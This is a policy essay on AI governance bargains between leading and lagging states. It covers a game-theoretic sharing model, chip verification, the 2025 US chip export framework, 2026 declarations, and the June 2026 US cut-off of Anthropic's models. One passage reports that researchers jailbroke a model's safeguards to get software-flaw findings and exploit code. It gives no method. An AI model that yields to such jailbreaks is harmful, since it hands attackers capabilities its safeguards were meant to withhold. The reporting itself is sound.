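Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends permanently and both race. No outside authority enforces the bargain, so it lasts only if each side prefers it to racing.

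Whether a bargain is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader and how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a bargain. If they are worth more, research is worth doing for the discoveries alone, and the laggard will race however far behind it is. In that case, a leader far ahead has little reason to share unless it badly fears the laggard's accidents, and a laggard close behind would rather try to win. A bargain may therefore be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the two race whatever the gap.

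One of the paper's examples shows this in numbers. The unit is the cost of one period's research.

- A state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one new discovery in ten is the breakthrough.
- An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period.
- Each state that does research causes failures that cost each state 0.25 a period on average.
- The winner of the race gains 1 a period, and the loser loses 4.
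- Both states value the next period at 95 percent of the present one, so 1 a period forever, starting next period, is worth 19 today.

Under the bargain, the leader's failures cost the laggard 0.25 a period. When the leader makes a discovery, the laggard nine times out of ten gets an older one worth 0.45 a period, or 8.55 today. One time in ten the leader has won, and the laggard loses 4 a period, or 76 today. The expected result of one period is

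−0.25 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 8.55 − 0.1 × 76) = −0.212.

The game continues after each period with probability 0.96, so the laggard's total is −0.212 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. The laggard loses from the bargain and will accept it only if racing is worse. The value of racing depends on the laggard's chance of catching up, so it changes with the gap. Solving the game gives these totals, which leave out what each state already earns from existing knowledge. The leader's totals start just after an ordinary discovery, when the leader has to choose whether to share.

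| Gap (discoveries) | Laggard: bargain | Laggard: race | Leader: share | Leader: withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Race, because the laggard refuses |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Bargain |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Race, because the leader refuses |
| 4 | −2.4 | −10.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 | Race, because the leader refuses |

Sharing can also start a race. If a leader that is two discoveries ahead shares one more than the bargain requires, its lead shrinks to one, and the laggard then does better by racing with what it has received.

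Lower stakes do not make the bargain acceptable to both sides in this example. If losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts at every gap, but the leader always refuses because it has much less to fear from a race.

The payoffs do not account for how much each side cares about rank. At a gap of two, the laggard prefers the bargain by only about 2.2 units, so humiliation that outweighed that would be enough to restart the race. The leader prefers the bargain by even less, 0.8 units.

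The bargain also does not slow the leader, which keeps a 4 percent chance of reaching the breakthrough in each period. It improves safety only by reducing the number of states that cause failures along the way from two to one. That is a small gain for people who, like Scher and colleagues, think the breakthrough itself is the main danger. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

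They also ask whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Sometimes it could, and in some cases payment works where sharing knowledge doesn't. But payments don't stop the gap from growing. The laggard may eventually fall so far behind that it wouldn't race even without the money, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before it reaches that point, and a leader that expects that has no reason to begin paying. The problem arises mainly when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off. Sharing knowledge avoids it by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat.

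Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could let the laggard use its AI through a programming interface without revealing how it works. They did not model this, but it looks much more like the payments than like shared knowledge. A state that only uses a foreign model falls further behind in building its own, so its threat to resume the race weakens every year, and so does the leader's reason to honour an access guarantee.

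The model simplifies a great deal. It has two players, while the Montreal and nuclear treaties had well over a hundred. It also counts AI discoveries in units, which nobody knows how to do for real ones, though Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. With other numbers, the narrow band in the example would be wider or wouldn't exist. The reasoning about threats carries over best to real negotiations, and it helps explain why the strongest laggards can expect the best offers.

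### Objections to the nuclear analogy, and the replies

Hatz and a co-author noted that AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and O'Keefe grants that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. Belfield replies that training a model takes physical resources, even if the trained model is intangible. A training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while every item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has at least six manufacturers.

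Computing power is a good thing for inspectors to monitor, but it is a weaker guide to where the limit should be, because the number of operations measures how much work went into a model, not how dangerous it is. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they set their limit low. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. Their treaty therefore also bans research, a much heavier demand than any in the nuclear treaty. Belfield's plan has no such ban, and Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers stopped needing ever more compute.

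People can also copy weights, unlike uranium, so one stolen model can run wherever there are chips. Letting states keep their current AI is therefore safe only if that AI is safe. Scher and colleagues say that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

Verification is the next problem. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether states could check compliance at an acceptable cost, or how well hardware checks would stand up to a determined government. Since then there has been more optimism. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Belfield describes some of the tools:

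- A registry could follow each advanced chip from factory to scrapyard, with reports from as few as six companies.
- A chip could answer a coded signal, and a late reply would suggest that somebody had moved it far away.
- A chip could need regular electronic permission to keep working.

The registry looks feasible soon, but it would show only where chips are, not what they are being used for. To check their use, Scher and colleagues want on-site inspectors, and they accept that this could leak secrets. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree its model inspection rules.

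Stafford and Trager instead argue that a bargain may not need perfect checks. In their model, the laggard can do research in secret but sometimes has no reason to, because cheating costs money, risks an accident that would expose it, and may bring little if the breakthrough is far away. In a separate version, the leader can hide its discoveries, and the bargain still holds for some values. These results come from computer calculations for particular numbers, so they show that a bargain can hold despite poor monitoring, not that it usually would.

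Another objection is that recipients can use what they receive to race, as India used the Canadian reactor. O'Keefe calls benefits that survive a recipient's defection potentially destabilising, and wants offers that strengthen recipients but don't let them keep weights and compute if they quit. Belfield's chips that stop working without permission would be one answer. But making an offer safer for the provider also makes it less protective of the recipient. In Stafford and Trager's game, the laggard can trust the leader because the laggard could still race. If the provider can switch everything off, the recipient has to rely on the provider's goodwill, and Iran's dealings with its nuclear suppliers suggest that some governments would put little trust in that.

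Leaders may also see little reason to share benefits. In the game, a leader shares only because it fears losing the race or fears the laggard's accidents, and few countries in 2026 give American companies cause for either fear. O'Keefe's argument for sharing with everyone else is partly moral and partly competitive, since China also offers technology to developing countries and a stingy American offer would lose to it. The competitive argument holds now, but it would not under a plan like that of Scher and colleagues, in which Washington and Beijing act together and small states have no other supplier. O'Keefe adds that arms control bodies have always struggled for funding.

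Belfield's plan avoids the question of who pays because recipients buy their own chips. But the reward is the lifting of a restriction that the providers imposed, which a recipient may reasonably see as coercion. The offer is also harder to present as compensation, a framing that helped make the Montreal fund acceptable.

### The official texts of 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans, but two declarations in autumn 2026 mentioned both control and access. In September the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. It said oversight should come "without widening the gap between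 countries in access to the benefits of AI". The only access it specifies is to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, not to models or chips.

By 22 September, leaders and ministers of the European Commission and 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the call. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

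President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise to build shutdown mechanisms into their models. The declaration sets no cap on training and offers no fund, chips or guaranteed access.

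Neither text makes access conditional on control, or control conditional on access. A state can endorse either one without giving up any AI development, and doing so gives it no right to anyone's technology. This makes the texts easy to sign, but it leaves open every question that a bargain would have to settle. One of these is verification, on which copies of the Paris text differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

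The Canadian copy lists six governments, with a note that the list is still open. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, lists nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. India is not on either list.

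The United States did sign a different text that month. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported that the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to step up efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. That agreement resembles O'Keefe's nonproliferation commitment, while the Call and the Paris Declaration come closer to the commitment on safety rules. O'Keefe meant benefit sharing to compensate states for accepting both commitments, but none of the three texts obliges anyone to fund benefit sharing.

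## The 2025 US rule that rationed AI chips by country

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and offered more to governments and companies that accepted American security and export rules. This is the closest any government has come to putting a bargain like Chips for Peace into law, but the United States wrote the terms alone and dropped them two days before companies had to comply.

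### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. BIS (2025) said it wanted to keep the strongest models, and the chips needed to train them, away from China and other states under American arms embargoes, while letting vetted buyers elsewhere share the benefits.

The exceptions divided the world into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The last group was the embargoed states and Macau, where the existing near-ban stayed in place. The middle group was everyone else, including India, Israel, Singapore,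 Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS gave two tests for the first group. The government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale of chips to banned buyers, and the country needed companies that would use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Being an American ally was not enough. Bean pointed out in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that Poland and Portugal were in the middle group even though they belong to NATO. Ten of the 27 EU members were in the first group, including Ireland, which has never joined NATO.

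A government in the middle group could raise its cap, but the rule set out no procedure for joining the first group. That makes the rule closed in Mukherjee's sense, though less so than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because BIS could have added a country at any time.

### What one country's cap came to

The rule counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

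The operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave each middle-group country 790,000,000 TPP. The same text allowed an approved company 1,582,500,000 TPP by the end of 2025, which the law firm Steptoe, in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, translates as 100,000 H100s. That works out at 15,825 per chip, and

790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 chips.

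The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000. The cap was a total for 2025 to 2027 and excluded chips that had arrived before 2025. BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. Because the cap was measured in performance, faster chips used it up sooner. A country could have bought about 20,000 chips with two and a half times the H100's TPP, roughly that of Nvidia's next generation.

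An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling, so 49,900 of them need about 70 megawatts. The campus that Oracle and OpenAI have been building in Abilene, Texas, is designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, 17 times as much. This one American site would therefore have used more power in 2026 than all the chips a dozen countries could buy under their caps, and its newer chips do more computing per watt.

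The cap was only one of several routes, and most of the others did not count against it.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Default country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Cap for a government with an agreement | up to 1,580,000,000 | up to 99,800 |
| Approved national company, per country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |
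| Approved company from the first group | at most 7 percent of its own total in any one middle-group country | depends on the company |

The third row was the offer to governments, which could have their country's cap raised by up to 100 percent if they gave the US formal assurances. The Biden administration described these as agreements to align a country's export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with those of the US. When the rule came out, no country was listed as having given them.

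### The route for approved companies

Company approval allowed many more chips than the doubled cap. A data-centre company from a middle-group country could apply to become a "National Validated End User", and its chips would no longer count toward its country's limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). By 2027, one such company could have had more than six times as many chips as its country's default cap, and the rule did not limit a country to one approved company. With two, the United Arab Emirates could have reached about 690,000 H100s.

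So the rule was much less of a limit on total chips than the figure of 50,000 suggests. The main thing it limited was chips outside American supervision, and the conditions for approval were demanding:

- The company could have no ties to the military or intelligence services of an embargoed state, and had to show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment.
- It had to follow American restrictions on investment in China, even if it had no American owners or staff.
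- Its buildings had to meet American government security standards, down to a ban on windows in the server rooms.
- It had to report its chips and customers twice a year, let BIS inspect its records and sites, and be able to show that the chips were still in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

Its government also needed an arrangement with the United States. If either side ended that arrangement, BIS could withdraw the company's approval. A recipient therefore couldn't count on the larger allocation, but the chips it already had would have stayed where they were, as with nuclear reactors.

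Companies from the first group had an easier route. A single approval let them build almost anywhere, as long as they kept at least 75 percent of their computing power inside the first group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States, so the rule favored the United States even over its close allies. An American company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have installed 140,000 in Malaysia, almost three times what Malaysian buyers could get under their country's cap. For a middle-group government that just wanted local computing power, the simplest option was to invite in an American company, which would keep control of the chips.

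### Using models without holding them

The rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights (trained parameters) of the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting their weights required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse to any company based outside the first group. A first-group company could still store the weights in a secure data centre in most middle-group countries.

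BIS exempted open-weight models and designed the training-computation threshold for closed models to rise as open ones improved. If anyone, including a Chinese company, published a stronger open model, the export control would no longer cover closed models trained with less computation than was needed to match the open one.

For the middle group, the bigger limit was on training. Approved companies could not train a model above the threshold in a middle-group country without American permission, however many chips they had, though they could adapt an existing model using up to 25 percent of the original computation. American export law also covered the weights of closed models trained above the threshold on American chips, so a company in Abu Dhabi or Bangalore that trained one would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad or even to give them to another company at home.

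The ban on large training runs made the framework an asymmetric restraint on AI development as well as on trade. The cap alone would not have stopped a country from building a large model. With all 49,900 chips in one data centre, running at about a third of their top speed, a country could have done 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. The supervised route offered far more chips but came with the ban.

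BIS put no new restrictions on using finished models through apps or programming interfaces, the kind of access that some Anthropic customers lost in June 2026. Countries in the middle group could use the best American systems, but the rule did not guarantee them access.

### How the middle group responded

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on "selected EU Member States" and argued that it was in America's interest for the EU to buy American chips without limits. They wrote that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland's government also objected and said it would try to get the decision changed.

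The Commission's complaint was about supply, not cost, and it also disputed the idea that a Polish buyer was riskier than a German one. The split also cut across the EU's single market, in which goods move freely between members. A German company that bought chips under the exception had to certify that it would not pass them on to a company in Poland without American permission. A larger cap for Poland would have reduced the shortage but kept the distinction between member states. Removing that distinction would have ended both complaints, so we can't tell from the European reaction which mattered more.

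India had objected for longer than any other country to being put in a lower class, but this time it bargained. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for building large American AI data centres in India and to identify the obstacles. India's response may have been mild partly because the cap did not yet constrain it. The Indian government's own AI programme had lined up about 18,700 chips by the end of January, well under half the limit. Trump was also new in office and had not written the rule, so India had good reason to wait and see what he would do.

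Other countries had more to lose materially. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that defenders of the rule badly understated the damage to countries such as Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. It says India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also staked their AI plans on getting more computing power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company sold cloud services in many of these places, warned that they would turn to Chinese suppliers. That possibility was enough to worry Washington, even though China was a weak alternative in early 2025 because its companies could not make enough advanced chips for their own market.

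The plainest complaint about the rule's ranking of countries came from the US government itself. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks. This is poor evidence of how those countries' governments felt, because an administration discarding its predecessor's rule has an interest in making it sound offensive. But it does show that US officials thought the insult worth mentioning alongside the lost sales.

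### Withdrawal, and the deals that replaced it

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it, but it did not repeal the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The episode gave other governments reason to doubt American offers, because this one had lasted four months and Commerce could have restored the restriction by changing its instructions to staff.

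The deals began that same week, while Trump was in the Gulf. By 15 May the United States and the Emirates had agreed a partnership around a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would include one of OpenAI's Stargate projects. The Emirates promised to tighten their rules against diversion and align their national security regulations further with America's. They also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those they built at home. The first two promises resemble the framework's conditions for governments. The third reverses the Montreal arrangement, because the country that accepts the limits also pays the provider.

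Press reports put the agreed volume at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The licences came slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 Commerce approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, subject to security and reporting requirements. Measured by TPP, each company's allocation equals about 90,000 to 130,000 H100s, depending on how one rates the GB300. The abandoned framework would have allowed an approved company the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

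The Gulf states got roughly as many chips, on similar security terms, as they could have got through the framework's company route. But they got them through a presidential visit and an agreement that named them as partners, rather than through an entry in a supplement to the export regulations. If a state cares about standing, it will value that difference, and the provider gives up little by offering it. The difference may also help explain why the Emirates accepted a demand for investment that was never part of the framework. Their other reasons included the much larger volumes of chips promised for later and their long dependence on American military protection.

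Individual deals are less useful than the framework to countries without a sovereign wealth fund. A poor country could have read the framework to learn what it had to do to get more chips, but to negotiate a deal it must first get the US government's attention.

The American AI Exports Program is open to more countries. Trump ordered it in July 2025 to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", so it is aimed at Chinese suppliers rather than dangerous AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government can then support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. This resembles the reactor financing that Nephew and Bowen recommend, but they want a country to give up enrichment in return,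 while the export program does not require the buyer to limit its own AI development. The packages still have to comply with American export controls. A country that builds its public services on one will find it expensive to switch.

Early in 2026 a BIS draft leaked that would have sorted purchases by size instead of by country. According to Fudan University, orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have received the lightest treatment, though even those could have carried strict compliance duties, and BIS withdrew the draft before issuing it. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that Commerce denied the Biden rule was coming back and called that rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Sorting by size is better for countries' standing, because a Polish and a German buyer of the same number of chips would fall under the same rule. In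 practice, many of the largest orders outside the first group would still have come from a few countries, whose governments would have noticed the pattern.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Throughout this period, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, though the US government became more willing to grant one. It allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, from mid-2025, and in January 2026 began reviewing sales of chips like the stronger H200 case by case. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as it had since 2023. But a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips in Malaysia could still rent time on chips owned by others.

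An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed state. That is about 760 H100s, or 1.5 percent of the old country cap. Data centres count together if they are linked to work as one. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions later.

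The same rule formally repealed most of the 2025 framework, including its control on model weights. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and it restored older licence requirements for a wider set of countries. The five do not include India or the EU members that the framework had capped. Qualifying American-owned buyers in the five countries are exempt if the seller reports the sale, so a Malaysian company may need a licence for chips that a qualifying American-owned competitor in Malaysia can buy without one.

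The framework had at least offered something in exchange for compliance. BIS (2026) presented the new rule purely as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions. Operators in third countries must turn away Chinese business or seek permission for it, but the rule doesn't offer them more chips in return. Malaysia has particular reason to be annoyed. In July 2025 it began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, which is the kind of step the framework would have rewarded with a higher cap. Washington still put Malaysia on the list sixteen months later.

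## Access to the strongest AI models and the June 2026 cut-off

The American chip rules left other countries free to use finished American models over the internet. In June 2026 the US government cut off this access too, for everybody at once, for 18 days. No state had accepted a limit on its own AI in return for the access, so this was not a bargain like the others, but it is good evidence of how offering model access in exchange for limits could go wrong.

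### Four ways to use someone else's model

Most people use a model as a web service, and the company that runs it can cut off their access at any time. As Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites without any order from Washington.

The company's government can also end access. Under sanctions law, the US Treasury can forbid American firms from dealing with a named person or organisation. Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Under export control law, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of a technology based on its destination, its use or the user's nationality.

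A state can instead run a copy of the model in its own data centre. Google, for example, sells a version of its cloud that can work with no outside connection. Nobody abroad can simply switch off such a copy, but it will become outdated if the provider stops sending new versions and repairs. Because the weights are its most valuable asset, the company will also want to seal them so that the host can't read them. If the seal needs a key that the company renews, the company can disable the copy by not renewing the key.

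Government testers get early access to models to look for dangerous abilities before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known tester outside the United States. It has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

Nobody can end access to published weights once people have downloaded them. The developer can only decline to publish the next model.

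### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use it as easily as defenders, so the company kept it from the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before others had a model as good. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

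Foreign organisations got access to Mythos early. In mid-April Anthropic expected to give it to British banks within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that names Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union.

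Anthropic gave access to organisations rather than states. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A country therefore got access through its important companies, and its government might get none. The EU's institutions were still asking for the model in June.

Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so the access it was sharing was a head start that would lose its value if delayed.

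### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter containing an export control order. It required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and kept its older models available.

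The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same code. It adds that the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. This is one party's account of the dispute.

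Chavez calls this the first use of export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. The order named no country, so it treated Britain the same as China. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, but British users got no exemption.

The material loss was small because customers had had Fable for three days, hardly long enough to build anything on it, and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Americans lost access too. Other governments were alarmed that the cut-off had happened so quickly and that the order had treated people differently based on their citizenship.

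### From Evian to the end of the controls

On 14 June the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). G7 leaders met the next day in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked to the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use the strongest models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post).

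On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The allies had proposed trusted-partner access for themselves, but American institutions received it first.

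The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no such promises to the other governments whose citizens had lost access. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

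The US government kept much of its control by less formal means. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In July, CNBC's sources said that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary.

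### The queue for new models

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic promised it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months and that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By September there was a newer version, 5.1, which Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported was still closed to the agency. A developer can therefore keep a promise of access to a named model without giving the recipient the newest version.

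Britain had been among the first to get access to new models, but it lost that position later that month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that, for the second time in a month, Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

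By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Because it was only a request, Washington can easily make it again.

This also matters for limits on AI, because a state that gives up building frontier models will want to know what the leaders are building. If its testers see a new model only when the leader's government allows it, the state can't check whether the leader is keeping its side of the agreement.

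### How the allies responded

The allies sought access while preparing to depend on it less. In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain. France had dropped its objections after getting informal assurances that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on goods such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and first asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. He did not get even an informal one, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank. By November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to Washington's next plans for the alliance.

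Work on European alternatives had started before the cut-off. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025, and ASML put €1.3 billion into the French developer Mistral that September. The Commission had also just proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort services for public bodies into four levels of assurance. According to Lawfare, a provider would have to show from the second level up that no foreign government could read the data or use a "kill switch". At the third level, the provider could not be under foreign control.

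The order added urgency to the debate in Europe. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said it "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. PYMNTS reported that some members of the European Parliament wanted the law to bind private companies that run critical infrastructure as well as public bodies. European leaders who otherwise agree on little called for frontier models of their own, according to Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*.

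These plans would reduce dependence on the United States less than their supporters hope. Chavez points out that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models, which Washington can also cut off.

The order was probably not aimed at Europe, since it hit American users as well. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe, whatever its merits as a security measure. Reiners calls it a hasty reaction with the only tool the administration had, and argues that a government trying to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways than telling its most profitable companies to stop selling. But a hospital that loses its software is equally badly off whatever the motive, and Washington could do the same thing to harm Europe deliberately.

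### What would make a guarantee believable

Reiners proposes that the United States guarantee Europe's access to American AI. He argues that fear of a cut-off pushes Europeans toward Chinese open-weight models and weakens the American-led alliance against China. The administration already accepts this reasoning for chips. It relaxed limits on chip sales to China because it expected buyers who couldn't get Nvidia's chips to buy Huawei's.

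The security objection applies to any such promise. If the Amazon jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, a guarantee without exceptions would have obliged the United States to leave Fable running for everyone who might misuse it. No government would sign that, so a real guarantee would include an exception for emergencies. The US government cited national security for its 12 June order, and a broadly worded exception would have allowed it to issue the same order. The value of the guarantee would depend on how narrow the exception was and who decided when it applied.

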